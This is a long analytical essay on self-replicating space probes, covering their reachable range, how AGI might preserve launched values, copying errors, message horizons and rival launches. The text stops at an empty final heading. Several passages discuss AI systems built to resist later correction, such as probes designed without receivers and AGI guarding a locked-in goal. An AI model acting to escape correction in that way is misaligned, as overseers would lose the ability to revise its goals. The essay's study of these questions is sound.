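# Self-replicating probes and the permanent lock-in of values across space

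## What are self-replicating probes, and how far could one launch reach?

A self-replicating probe is a spacecraft that can build working copies of itself from material at its destination. It is often called a von Neumann probe, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out how a machine could copy itself. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes his design, which has three working parts and a coded blueprint. A constructor builds whatever the blueprint specifies, a copier duplicates the blueprint, and a controller runs the two in turn and gives the new machine a copy of the blueprint. Because the copier duplicates the blueprint without interpreting it, the blueprint doesn't need to describe itself, and the new machine can repeat the cycle.

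Ronald Bracewell suggested in 1960 that a civilisation might send slow messenger probes between the stars. *Technosignature Searches of Interstellar Objects* (2025) recounts how Frank Tipler, and later Robert Freitas and Francisco Valdes, combined that idea with von Neumann's into probes that could spread through the whole galaxy. Freitas published a detailed design in 1980. The probe would run on nuclear fusion, carry a self-copying payload weighing 500 tons, and take 500 years to make a copy, mostly because it would gather fuel so slowly.

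Such probes could gain their senders the cosmic endowment, which is all the matter and energy that Earth-originating civilisation could ever reach and use. The endowment is finite because cosmic expansion is accelerating and carries galaxies out of range. The observable universe extends to 46.1 billion light-years, but any galaxy now more than 18 billion light-years away is already unreachable, according to Freethink's *94% of the universe's galaxies are permanently beyond our reach*. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that probes could reach about 6 × 10^18 stars at half the speed of light and 2 × 10^20 at 99%, in a passage reposted online as *Nick Bostrom how big is the cosmic endowment*. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) gives a range of 10^18 to 10^20 if no other civilisation occupies the territory. Arbital's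 *Cosmic endowment* puts the number at 4 × 10^20.

The philosopher William MacAskill made value lock-in a central concern of *What We Owe the Future* (2022). The economist Robin Hanson, reviewing the book in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, defines lock-in as the point at which the values that control actions stop changing. A more exact definition is an event after which the values guiding a civilisation are very unlikely to leave a range much narrower than the one open before, though they can still shift a little within it.

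The worry about self-replicating probes is that the sender's values would determine what most of the reachable universe is used for. This would happen if one launch reached a large share of that universe; the probes kept their original values; nobody could later correct, overtake or displace them; and the launch came before humanity had settled what it wants. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* includes the settlement of space resources among the decisions that may come soon and have very persistent effects. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* sets a high bar for persistence, looking for effects that last about as long as extinction would. Reach is the condition that physics can test most directly, and the standard calculation is in Armstrong and Sandberg's *Eternity in six hours* (2013).

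### The replicator and its brakes

Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, used exploratory engineering, which means working out what future engineers could plausibly build within known physics. They assumed that people will eventually be able to do anything nature does, and that any task that can be performed can be automated. From this they concluded that self-replicating machines and artificial intelligence will arrive, "one way or another", within a few millennia.

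They separate the replicator, the self-copying payload that arrives, from the probe, which is the replicator plus its rockets and fuel. They take Freitas's 500 tons as an upper limit for the replicator's mass because his assumptions were so cautious. At the other extreme is a theoretical molecular assembler that would be far lighter than a bacterium, but nobody knows how to build one. Acorns fall in between. The smallest weigh about a gram, and an acorn is in effect a solar-powered machine that grows a large factory for making more acorns. Data storage adds little mass, because DNA holds about 9 × 10^20 bits per gram and the blueprints and control software would fit into a few grams. They settle on 30 grams, including the AI and the manipulator arms, which is a judgement about what looks reasonable rather than a figure derived from a design.

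Getting the probe up to speed is the easier part, because the launcher stays at home. Coilguns or lasers could do the pushing, and the probe need not carry fuel for it. Stopping is harder. A probe that cannot slow down flies straight through its target galaxy, so it has to carry its own brakes, and the fuel for those brakes limits how fast it can travel. The relativistic rocket equation gives the relation:

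Δv = c × tanh[(I/c) × ln(m₀/m₁)]

Here Δv is the speed the probe has to lose, c is the speed of light, m₀ is the mass before braking and m₁ the mass that remains, in this case the 30-gram replicator. The term I/c measures how much push the rocket gets from its fuel. Turned round to give the starting mass, the equation reads:

m₀ = m₁ × exp[artanh(Δv/c) ÷ (I/c)]

The starting mass therefore grows exponentially as the speed rises or the fuel gets weaker. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate I/c as 0.0397 for nuclear fission, 0.0843 for fusion and 0.567 for matter-antimatter annihilation. To stop from half the speed of light, a fission probe with a 30-gram payload needs a starting mass of about 31 tons. To stop from 99% of light speed, it would need 2.9 × 10^27 kilograms, which is more than the mass of Jupiter. They therefore assign each type of rocket a speed that keeps its starting mass practical,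 and round that mass up.

| Braking rocket | Speed (share of light speed) | Probe mass | Maximum reach (billion light-years) | Galaxies in reach | Launch time, 30-gram replicator | Launch time, 500-ton replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tons | 4.0 | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tons | 7.6 | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 13.3 | 4.13 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

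The launch times assume that the launcher uses all the energy from a system of collectors around the Sun. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated the distances by tracing a probe's path through an expanding universe, and expressed them in today's distances. Raising probe speed from 50% to 99% of light speed multiplies the number of reachable galaxies by about 36. Even the fastest probes reach only about 2.4% of the bright galaxies in the observable universe. These counts don't independently support Bostrom's star figures, because Bostrom and colleagues cite Armstrong and Sandberg for their range.

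In earlier models of space settlement, colonists moved from star to star and gathered resources at each stop. Armstrong and Sandberg instead propose sending probes straight to every target galaxy, an approach they call high fan-out. A longer trip between galaxies takes hardly more energy than a short one because the probe coasts nearly all the way, whereas zigzagging from galaxy to galaxy wastes time while the targets recede. On arrival, a replicator builds collectors around a local star and sends slower probes to the other stars in its galaxy. Two or three stages would cover every reachable star, so there would be few generations of copying between the launch and the last colony.

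### Sunlight from a dismantled planet

The energy comes from a Dyson swarm, which is many separate solar collectors orbiting the Sun. Armstrong and Sandberg propose building it with material from Mercury. Half of the planet's mass, spread over a sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun, would give 3.92 kilograms per square metre, equivalent to a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. They consider that ample because a mirror could be a far thinner film stretched over struts.

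Mining starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. A tenth of the available energy lifts material off the planet, at about nine megajoules per kilogram, and the rest goes into processing or is lost. The lifted material takes five years to become working collectors in orbit, which beam power back and speed up the mining. Growth is slow for decades and then very fast. Mercury is completely dismantled after 31 years and 85 days, and most of the mass leaves in the last four years. Changing the assumptions shifts the date but doesn't alter the pattern much, provided the feedback works. The process also has to run without human labour. Pulling Mercury apart against its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10^30 joules, more than the kinetic energy of all the probes in the most energy-intensive of the three launches.

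That most expensive launch, the fusion one, gives the paper its title. Two probes for each of 762 million galaxies make 1.52 billion probes. A 15-ton probe at 80% of light speed carries 8.99 × 10^20 joules of kinetic energy, so the whole fleet needs

1.52 × 10^9 × 8.99 × 10^20 J ≈ 1.37 × 10^30 J.

The Sun puts out 3.8 × 10^26 watts. The collectors turn a third of that into useful power and the launcher passes on half of what it receives, which leaves about 6.3 × 10^25 watts for the probes. Dividing the energy by the power gives about 21,600 seconds, or six hours.

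If Freitas's 500-ton replicator replaces the 30-gram one, everything grows by a factor of nearly 17 million, and six hours become 11,400 years. That is a very long time for any human institution to keep a project going, but a short delay compared with flights that last billions of years. The size of the replicator therefore greatly affects who would have the resources for a launch and how quickly they could finish it, but has rather little effect on how far the probes would get.

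### Fuel, dust and the width of a probe

Armstrong and Sandberg identify rocket efficiency and the amount of dust between galaxies as their most vulnerable assumptions. Both appear in exponential terms, so small errors in either lead to large errors in the results.

Armstrong and Sandberg assume, "somewhat arbitrarily", that a fission rocket extracts 90% of the energy theoretically available from uranium 235, and they note that current reactor designs could exceed 50%. Putting 50% into their equations raises the mass of the probe from 31 tons to about 3,400. Launching the heavier probes would still take only about two days of sunlight, so energy is not the obstacle, but fuel might be. They estimate that Mercury holds about 3 × 10^15 kilograms of uranium, and if it resembles uranium on Earth, less than 1% of that is uranium 235. The heavier fleet would then need about thirty times as much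 uranium 235 as Mercury has. Its builders would have to mine other planets, convert the more common uranium 238 into fuel, or switch to fusion.

The plan is conservative in other respects. It leaves out all exotic ways of braking, such as a magnetic sail that pushes against the target galaxy's magnetic field. It also leaves out the effect of cosmic expansion, which reduces the speed a probe has to lose at the end of a very long flight.

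Dust is harder to dismiss. At 99% of light speed, a grain of about 1.5 × 10^-12 kilograms, roughly a hundredth of a millimetre across, strikes with the energy of a grenade blast. Armstrong and Sandberg take that as the most a probe could survive. The number of probes needed for one to arrive, on average, is

R = exp(dAρ),

where d is the distance, A the cross-section of the probe and ρ the number of dangerous grains per unit of volume. The product dAρ is the average number of fatal collisions along the way. With a cross-section of one square centimetre, 2.79 × 10^-28 dangerous grains per cubic centimetre and the longest trip of 4.09 billion parsecs (13.3 billion light-years), they get R = 30.7. (Their text at one point gives the distance as 4.09 megaparsecs, but their table and the arithmetic require gigaparsecs. The same inputs in fact give a figure nearer 34.)

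They round up to 40 probes per galaxy "in order to guarantee that one arrives", but the formula only ensures that one arrives on average. If each probe has a one in 34 chance, all 40 fail about three times in ten. This problem applies only to the most distant galaxies and is easy to fix. Sending about 160 probes per galaxy would cut the failures to about one in a hundred and raise the energy needed from 2.3 hours of sunlight to about nine.

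With ten times more dust, the exponent would rise from about 3.5 to 35 and R to roughly 10^15 probes per galaxy, which would take billions of years of sunlight to launch. Armstrong and Sandberg conclude that travel beyond the Local Group, the Milky Way's immediate neighbourhood, would then become problematic. By their own formula, though, if 40 probes were sent to each galaxy, one would still get through on average at distances up to about 1.4 billion light-years, a region with some five million galaxies. Slower probes would also do better. At 80% of light speed R is below 2, so ten times the dust could raise it to about a thousand at most, lengthening the fusion launch from six hours to around four months. The dust density they use is also an upper limit, set by X-ray observations.

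The assumed width of the probe deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets. Cross-section and dust density are multiplied together in the exponent, so a tenfold increase in either has the same effect. One square centimetre is plausible for a 5-kilogram antimatter probe packed into a long rod. If the same figure applies to the 15-ton fusion probe, as the low values of R suggest, that probe would be 150 kilometres long at the density of water. A compact version would be about three metres across and would hit tens of thousands of times more grains. It could probably survive harder impacts than a small probe, but it would need real shielding. Armstrong and Sandberg mention a light disposable shield that flies ahead and ionises incoming particles so that a magnetic field can deflect them. They do not work out the details, so the reach given in the table for the heavier probes depends on a shield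 that has not yet been designed.

Dust is also much thicker inside galaxies than between them. Armstrong and Sandberg accept that this may rule out a launch directly from the Sun, and they suggest staging points a few thousand parsecs outside the Milky Way. The detour adds little delay on their timescale, but it requires a round of settlement before the main launch.

### From existence proof to working machines

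*Space races*, a follow-up report, describes the 2013 model as an existence proof that settlement on this scale is physically feasible, and adds that the model was never optimised for speed. The six-hour figure should be read in the same way. Armstrong and Sandberg do not expect a launch to happen exactly as they describe. They argue that most steps have alternatives, so the plan could survive the failure of one component. This is true of the brakes and of the launcher, which could be a coilgun, a laser or a particle beam. But self-replication has no such substitute, because dismantling Mercury, building the swarm and settling distant galaxies all depend on machines that make more machines.

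In *Cosmic expansion is a given. Who inherits the cosmos is not*, the physicist Jay Olson expects someone to start the process late this century, and life to spread throughout the Milky Way in under a million years and throughout the Local Group in 20 million. Physics allows this schedule, but whether it is realistic depends on the machines.

Engineers have studied those machines for more than four decades. NASA examined a self-replicating lunar factory in the early 1980s, and Freitas drew on that work for his probe. The most confident advocate today is Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada, whose research centre is devoted to self-replication. In *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025), he calls the technology a near-term capability and thinks it may arrive before the engines for interstellar flight. According to *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry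 and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026), he bases this view on progress in 3D printing, robotics and electronics production, which together suggest that factories will need less and less human help.

Progress on the separate technologies is weaker evidence of feasibility than a machine that has made a complete copy of itself. A full replicator has to find ore, refine it, and make every one of its own components, including its computer chips and the tools that make the chips. If there is even one component it cannot make, it depends on deliveries, and none will reach another galaxy. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry* calls full replication "a strong and dangerous requirement" and bases its own scenario on something weaker: partial copying, local repair, scavenging and a stock of spare modules. That might be enough for probes among nearby stars, where a mature base could send replacements, but not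 for a 30-gram payload that arrives alone after billions of years.

Living cells remain the clearest working example of complete self-replication from raw materials, so Armstrong and Sandberg rely on acorns and bacteria as examples and leave open a biological route through engineered cells. In December 2026, *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) reported that robots were only just learning to fold a single towel. This is a poor guide to how soon a machine could build its own motors, because cloth is unusually awkward to handle and a lunar factory would work mostly with rigid parts. But it does suggest that the general-purpose handling a replicator would need for unplanned repairs is still at an early stage.

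## Would the probes keep the values they were launched with?

A launch could fix how distant galaxies are used only if the probes that arrive still have their original instructions and interpret them the same way. *AGI and Lock-in*, a report by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the most detailed case that this is feasible. It argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at nearly all mental work, would let an institution preserve a detailed set of values and act on them for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions. The report doesn't predict that anyone will do this, and its claim depends on engineers first learning how to give an AGI the goals they intend. The methods for preserving values would preserve a mistaken goal just as well.

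William MacAskill summarises the method in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* with the example of a dominant world power that wants to make a constitution permanent. The power trains an AGI to understand the constitution and pursue enforcing it as a goal, then puts that AGI in charge of the police and the military. It stores copies of the AGI's neural weights, the numbers that determine how the system behaves, in several places. The working AGIs' weights change as they learn, so the power periodically reloads the original and has it check whether they still have the same goal. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. A probe could use the same method by carrying a sealed copy of the original alongside the working one.

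### Keeping the file intact

The simplest kind of error correction keeps several copies of every bit and regularly resets them all to the majority value. Suppose the values and the mind that interprets them take up 10^15 bits. That is 125 terabytes, a little more than the 100 terabytes that Armstrong and Sandberg consider a reasonable estimate for the connections in a human brain. Suppose also that each stored bit has a one-in-a-billion chance of flipping between repairs, independently of the others.

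With three copies, the vote on a bit goes wrong only if at least two of them flip in the same interval. There are three possible pairs, so the chance of losing any bit in the whole file is about

3 × (10^-9)^2 × 10^15 = 0.003,

or 0.3% per repair cycle. With five copies, three have to flip together, which can happen in ten ways:

10 × (10^-9)^3 × 10^15 = 10^-11.

Even that adds up over a long enough period. A billion years of daily repairs comes to 3.65 × 10^11 cycles.

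| Copies of each bit | Chance of losing any bit, per repair cycle | Expected losses over a billion years of daily repair |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3% | 1.1 billion bits |
| 5 | 10^-11 | 3 or 4 bits |
| 7 | 3.5 × 10^-20 | about 10^-8 bits |

Each extra pair of copies lowers the risk by a factor of about 300 million. At the storage density of DNA, 10^15 bits weigh about a microgram, so even hundreds of copies would add negligible mass to a 30-gram replicator.

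Daily repair needs power and working parts, though, and a probe coasting between galaxies may have neither. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a payload that can stay inert between stars could probably stay inert between galaxies too. Damage would then build up for the whole journey and be corrected only at the end, by a single majority vote among the copies. Even if one bit in a hundred flipped on the way, 23 copies would keep the chance of losing any bit to about 0.1%.

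But voting only helps if the damage is scattered and the storage material survives. If the material breaks down, all the copies are lost. Centauri Dreams' *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (2026) asks whether any known materials strategy could survive even 10,000 years of transit, and the flights that Armstrong and Sandberg describe last far longer. The article is mainly about whether a probe could make all its own parts and whether those parts would age too fast. Ageing on that scale would also threaten the stored values, but it would be more likely to disable the probe than to leave it working with different values.

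Whole copies can also perish, in accidents or attacks. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, worked out how many backups it would take to have some chance of surviving forever. If μ is the chance that any one copy perishes in a given period, and N(t) is the number of copies in period t, the chance of never losing them all is the product, over all periods, of

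1 − μ^N(t).

With a fixed number of copies, this product shrinks to zero because the same small risk of total loss recurs indefinitely. If the number grows, the risk can fall quickly enough for the product to stay above zero. Sandberg and Armstrong proved that logarithmic growth, which is extremely slow, is sufficient if the base of the logarithm is smaller than 1/μ. For example, if each copy had a one-in-ten chance of being lost per century, a base of five would be enough, and there would be about 13 copies after a billion centuries.

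The proof assumes that copies are lost independently and that a surviving copy can replace lost ones. Sandberg and Armstrong expect the main danger in practice to be risks that affect every copy in the same way, such as a fault in the system that detects and replaces missing copies. Spreading copies across galaxies protects them from local disasters. But once cosmic expansion has carried those galaxies out of reach of one another, they can't send each other replacements, so each isolated region has to maintain its own backups.

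### Interpreting the file in the same way

A probe's behaviour could change even if the file storing its values stays intact. It has to cope with places its makers never saw, and what it learns there may change how it applies its instructions. How serious this is depends on how the AI represents its values. If they sit in a separate component, such as an explicit formula for ranking outcomes, the AI can learn anything else without changing them, so it only has to preserve the file. Human values seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and ways of thinking. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that AGI might be similar, in which case new experience could sometimes shift its goals.

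Hanson's objection in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* is strongest here. He argues that immortality is far from enough to make values stable. Firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change a great deal, and people's values change within a lifetime. Software can also last forever, but it "consistently rots". Hanson also sees many good reasons to doubt that an AGI would have the separate value component that some people imagine.

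Not all of his examples apply to probes. Software usually decays because the systems around it change, but a probe can carry its whole computing environment with it. Firms and nations change partly because new people replace the old ones, whereas a probe can build successors from the original design. Individual people are the closest parallel because they change by learning, as a probe would.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest several ways to guard against changes in the AIs' values. An institution could return its AIs to a tested state after each task, or have freshly loaded copies supervise those that have run for a long time. For a hard decision, it could load several copies of the original, brief each one differently in case the briefing biased the answer, and have them debate. A majority vote among AIs with slightly different histories would cancel out random changes.

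Voting wouldn't cancel a change that affected every copy of the original in the same way. If all the copies responded to some discovery by reinterpreting their goal, they would agree and the check would pass. A very cautious institution could forbid any line of thought that might have this effect, and in the extreme case it would stop doing philosophy. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to. They add that if careful reflection leads everyone to similar conclusions, only institutions that refuse to reflect could keep arbitrary values.

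Whether the probes keep their values depends partly on when they are launched. Probes launched at technological maturity, when nearly all feasible technology has been developed, would have less left to discover. Probes launched earlier would either have to learn more on the way, which would give their goals more chances to shift, or stop themselves from learning, which would make them less able to handle surprises.

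### Why the number of generations matters

Small changes in values matter more if they help a colony spread. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modelled a wave of settlement in which seeds land at stars, grow into colonies and send out more seeds. The model makes four main assumptions: colonists' values vary or can mutate, each colony acts on its own values, nobody enforces property rights in empty territory, and the process runs for many generations. The average number of new seeds that each colony successfully delivers to the next region is

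G = R ÷ (C × A),

where R is what the colony can spend on seeds by the time it launches, C is the cost of a seed, and A is the number that have to leave for one to survive the trip.

Suppose G, the number of surviving seeds per colony, is greater than one at the leading edge. A colony could then launch a little earlier, or aim a little further, and still have enough surviving offspring to keep its line going. Its descendants would pull ahead and become the new leading edge. This continues until G falls to exactly one, when colonies at the front put all their resources into seeds. Whatever the first settlers wanted, the colonists at the front are descended from those who gave up everything else for speed.

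Hanson presents these assumptions as reasonable but not the only reasonable ones. Ten years later, his *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008) made the outcome depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate their behaviour during a crucial era. High fan-out would be a strong form of coordination, because a single sender would choose all the target galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg reply to Hanson that, with high fan-out, at most two steps might separate the original culture from any of its colonies, leaving "far less opportunity for this form of evolutionary convergence".

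Suppose one colony in a million has slightly more expansionist values and leaves 10% more daughter colonies per generation than the others. After two generations, such colonies still make up only about 1.2 in a million. After 200, they outnumber the rest by about 190 to one.

The two steps are voyages, however, and each is followed by a lot of copying at the destination. A 30-gram replicator would have to double about 80 times to convert half the mass of a planet like Mercury. Selection could in principle favour faster-growing machines during that time. But all the machines would be within a few light-hours of the stored original, so the colony could test each new one before switching it on. Machines inspected this way would not act independently, as Hanson's model requires colonies to do.

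Shulman had already argued, in a 2012 post on his blog Reflective Disequilibrium, that selection would have little effect even in an open race. He imagines two civilisations that start expanding at the same time: the Locusts, who care only about expansion, and the Eudaimonians, who want to fill the universe with happy lives. The Eudaimonians can expand almost as fast if they put off everything else until they have reached the most distant galaxies. Their only handicap is that their probes must carry extra instructions for what to do afterwards. Shulman suggests that these might take up a billionth of a probe's data and slow it by a trillionth, which would leave the Eudaimonians a hundredth of a light-year behind after ten billion light-years. In an infinite universe even that gap would eventually decide the race, but cosmic expansion ends the race long before then.

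In the comments on the post, Hanson accepted the logic but thought that waiting so long would take "a lot of foresight and self-control". Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a patient human. His answer works for machines that keep their goals, but Hanson's point still applies to settlers who can change their minds during the wait. Shulman's trillionth is an illustrative guess, but a set of instructions weighs so little that the handicap would be tiny on any plausible estimate.

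### Errors in the hardware

Copying could also go wrong without any change to the stored values. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, compares probes to ribosomes, the parts of a living cell that build proteins. Ribosomes contain proteins, so a faulty ribosome helps to build faulty successors. Below a critical level of accuracy, the errors compound until the cell can no longer make proteins, which biologists call an error catastrophe. Above that level, where living cells normally stay, the error rate stabilizes. A probe's machines also cut, weld and weigh with limited precision, so each generation might be a little worse than the last even if its blueprint is perfect.

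In Kowald's toy model, a probe loses 5% of its function with each copy and can no longer reproduce once its function falls to 10%. With stars five light-years apart, the probes cover the first 100 light-years in 29,000 years but take another 114,000 to cover the next 100. They die out after 45 generations, before they reach 225 light-years.

Kowald assumes the decline in his model rather than deriving it. He agrees that engineers could build a probe without this problem, but argues that nobody would fund one, because senders with limited lifespans want results soon and cheaper, less precise probes reproduce faster. That may be true of explorers, but a sender who wanted to permanently control how the universe is used would have a reason to fund the more precise probe.

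High fan-out doesn't remove the problem entirely. At a loss of 5% per copy, three generations would leave a probe with 86% of its function, but the 80 doublings needed to process a planet would leave less than 2%, so the machines would have to stay above the critical accuracy. Their precision needn't all come from the machines that built them, though. Machinists can make plates flatter than any they started with by working three plates against one another in turn, and a replicator could check its parts against physical standards in a similar way.

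An error catastrophe would limit how far the probes spread, but it would not change their values. Kowald, who argues for this limit, assumes that probes will "never change their minds or question their mission".

### Colonies that are free to change

Values are much less likely to stay stable if the probes establish societies. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), which proposes putting a supervising AI on every probe, considers billions of galaxies, each with millions of star systems slowly drifting away from their parent civilisations. Even if any one system is very unlikely to go badly wrong, the paper calls the outcome across all of them "a statistical inevitability". For example, four billion galaxies with a million settled systems each would contain 4 × 10^15 systems, and if one in a trillion went badly wrong, there would be 4,000 of them.

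The same calculation applies to machines with a fixed goal, but their designers can lower the failure rate by adding copies and checks. A society that lets its members argue, migrate and raise children as they like has no equivalent way to lower it. Hanson's examples of firms and nations fit this case well. A sender could avoid the problem by designing inhabitants who never want to change, as MacAskill warns future rulers might do, but such a colony would be more like a fixed-goal machine than a free society.

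A few thousand stray systems wouldn't undo a lock-in unless they could spread, since nearly all the territory would still follow the original values. Larger changes could undo it, but they wouldn't give the launchers their control back. If a replicator's goal shifts because of a misinterpretation, the new goal is no more likely than the old one to be one that humanity would choose. If selection causes the shift, Hanson's model suggests it would be towards expansion for its own sake. In a free society, change might well be for the better, and the inhabitants would decide on it. But people who had no say in the launch would still have none, whether or not the original values survived.

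## Could the probes be corrected, overtaken or displaced after launch?

People who regretted a launch, or who never agreed to it, might try to undo it. They could send the probes new instructions, launch faster probes to arrive first, or take the settled territory by force.

### Sending new instructions

Radio messages travel at the speed of light, so they can overtake probes that left long before them. The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light-years away, and a probe at 99% of light speed would take about 25,000 years longer than light to get there. Anyone at home who changed their mind within about 25,000 years of launch could still get a message to Andromeda before the probe landed. With a probe at half the speed of light, they would have about 2.5 million years.

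A correction could still work if it arrived after the probes did. In MacAskill's sketch of space settlement for Forethought, the spacecraft carry an AGI and tiny general-purpose robots that build an industrial base on arrival, including a radio telescope array to receive further instructions. The home civilization could then correct the probes for as long as its signals could reach them. Early correction would fail only if the probes had no receiver or if their designers had programmed them to ignore new instructions.

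A sender who wanted permanence would build the probes without receivers. Allowing correction would require the sender to decide whose messages count, because anyone with a powerful enough transmitter could control a probe that obeyed any strong signal. Cryptographic signatures could solve that problem if they stayed secure for millions of years, but they would only prove that a message came from the holder of the key. If a small group kept the key, only that group could revise the plans.

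### How far a conversation can stretch

Cosmic expansion limits messages as well as probes. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (Olson, 2022) puts the horizon, the greatest distance that light leaving now can ever cover, at about 16.6 billion light-years, a little less than Freethink's 18 billion. The voyage and all later messages must fit within that distance, and each uses up as much of it as light could have covered in the same time.

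Suppose a probe travelling at almost the speed of light settles a galaxy at distance R. The voyage and a message home together cover 2R, so the message gets through only if 2R is less than the maximum distance a probe can reach. The galaxies that meet this condition lie within half that distance. Because volume grows with the cube of the radius, they make up one-eighth of the reachable galaxies, and the other seven-eighths can never send a message home.

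An answer from home uses a third R. Only galaxies within a third of the maximum radius could report their arrival and hear back, and they make up 1/27 of the total. Olson doesn't state this last figure, but it follows from his general formula. If v is the speed of expansion as a share of light speed, the share of the settled volume that can exchange at least n messages with home is

1 ÷ (1 + vn)^3.

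| Speed of expansion (share of light speed) | Colonies that can report home | Colonies that can report and get an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 50% | 28% |
| 50% | 30% | 13% |
| 80% | 17% | 6% |
| 99% | 13% | 4% |

A faster expansion adds more distant galaxies, most of them out of contact. Any galaxy that would stay in contact under a slower expansion also stays in contact under a faster one. Olson assumes that the expansion keeps a constant speed relative to the galaxies it passes, which requires probes to stop and speed up again, so the shares would be somewhat different for probes that coast all the way.

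These shares apply to corrections that depend on news from the colony, but people at home could decide without any news that they had launched the wrong values. On Olson's budget, even the most distant galaxies that probes could reach at 99% of light speed would stay within range of a message from home for more than 150 million years after launch. A correction sent even a million years after launch could therefore reach every colony willing to listen.

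Home mostly could not correct a fault that appears during the flight or after landing, such as a colony misreading its instructions. Neighbouring colonies might be able to help. In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), the philosopher Toby Ord calculates that nearby groups of galaxies could still make hundreds of round-trip exchanges before expansion isolates them from one another in about 150 billion years. Olson's formula allows about 2,770 one-way messages between the Milky Way and NGC 300, the nearest large galaxy outside the Local Group, but only about 70 with the Perseus–Pisces supercluster, 230 million light-years away. Within the Local Group there is no limit. But neighbours that left home with the same instructions might have the same fault.

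The horizon also affects who would want to settle the far region. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that an AI that cared only about its home planet would still gather resources from across the cosmos to build computers and fortifications. Olson replies that such an AI gains nothing from colonies that can no longer signal home, and compares settling beyond that point to colonising the inside of a black hole. An AI with only local goals would therefore stop with up to seven-eighths of the available volume unclaimed. The rest would go to senders who care about distant places for their own sake, or to colonies that each decide for their own reasons to settle the next galaxy. In the second case, expansion could continue even after the original values had drifted.

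All these limits assume that dark energy, which drives the accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density, but recent observations cast some doubt on that. According to *Breaking Free from the Swampland of Impossible Universes through the DESI Portal* (2026), the second data release from a large galaxy survey, the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, favours changing dark energy at 3.1 standard deviations when combined with measurements of the cosmic microwave background. Adding supernovae changes this to between 2.8 and 4.2, depending on the catalogue, or to about 3.2 or 3.3 after recalibration. Physicists usually require five before they announce a discovery, and Li, Du and colleagues (2026) stress in *Dark Energy in the DESI Era* that new physics is difficult to separate from systematic errors.

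Fading dark energy wouldn't necessarily remove the horizon, because by Ord's analysis the number of reachable galaxies stays finite as long as the expansion keeps accelerating. If the acceleration stopped for good, messages and rival probes could eventually reach any colony. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, reports that some of the data hint at a remote possibility that the universe will collapse, which would end every colony whatever its values.

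### Launching something faster

If the probes ignored messages, people at home could send replacements. In *Space races*, Anders Sandberg gives the condition for a later launch to arrive first:

L × (1/v₁ − 1/v₂) > d.

L is the distance to the target, v₁ the speed of the original probes, v₂ the speed of the later ones and d the delay between the launches. The formula ignores cosmic expansion, which makes little difference over the distances below. Those distances are based on a delay of 1,000 years.

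| Original probes (share of light speed) | Later probes | Later probes arrive first beyond |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 1,010 light-years |
| 80% | 99% | 4,200 light-years |
| 99% | 99.9% | 110,000 light-years |
| 99.9% | 99.99% | 1.1 million light-years |

Slow probes are therefore easy to overtake. If the original probes travelled at half the speed of light, a replacement fleet that left 1,000 years later at 99% would beat them to nearly all of the Milky Way, which is around 100,000 light-years across. Over longer distances, even a small difference in speed matters. In *Capturing the cosmos*, Olson finds that probes travelling at 51% of light speed would reach the nearest large galaxy about 100,000 years before probes travelling at 50%.

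A slow launch also leaves most reachable galaxies open to later, faster probes. Probes travelling at 99% of light speed can reach about 36 times as many galaxies as probes at 50%, so even if the slower probes could hold every galaxy in their range, more than 97% of those within the faster probes' range would remain open.

A probe becomes much harder to overtake as its speed approaches that of light. Even light would reach Andromeda only 25,000 years before a probe launched at the same time and travelling at 99% of light speed. Dust and radiation also limit how fast a probe can safely travel, and if the first launch already travels at that limit, nobody can overtake it. Cosmic expansion can then make the lead permanent, because some of the galaxies that the first probes will settle are already out of a rival's range by the time it sets off. Launches made with nearly mature technology are therefore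 the hardest to undo, while an early, crude launch could still lose most of its territory to better probes.

Sandberg finds that if two groups start together and know each other's plans, the one with more resources wins, because it can send faster probes to all the same places. Extra resources stop helping once probes reach the speed limit, and the poorer group may then gamble on risky probes, hoping its rival's fail on the way.

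A poorer group could also collect resources nearby before it heads for distant targets. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources reaches a target 200 light-years away in 240 years. Its rival, limited to 55% of light speed, would need about 360 years. But if the rival first settles nearby stars and uses their resources for a faster launch, it arrives in 214 years. It has to gather resources for at least seven years to gain enough speed, and for no more than 40 to catch up. The example leaves out the time needed to turn a new star system into a launch site, which Sandberg elsewhere puts at about 40 years. Adding that would raise the rival's time to about 254 years, and it would lose. The strategy is much stronger over intergalactic distances, where 40 years hardly matters. The richer group could prevent this by claiming the nearby stars itself.

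Arriving first doesn't guarantee control of a whole galaxy. Replacement probes launched 1,000 years later at 99.9% of light speed would reach Andromeda about 22,000 years before probes travelling at 99% of light speed. But a colony spreading from a single landing site can't cross a galaxy 100,000 or more light-years wide in that time. Unless the faster fleet landed in many places at once, the slower one would still find unclaimed stars, and the two would have to divide the galaxy or fight over it.

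### Taking territory by force

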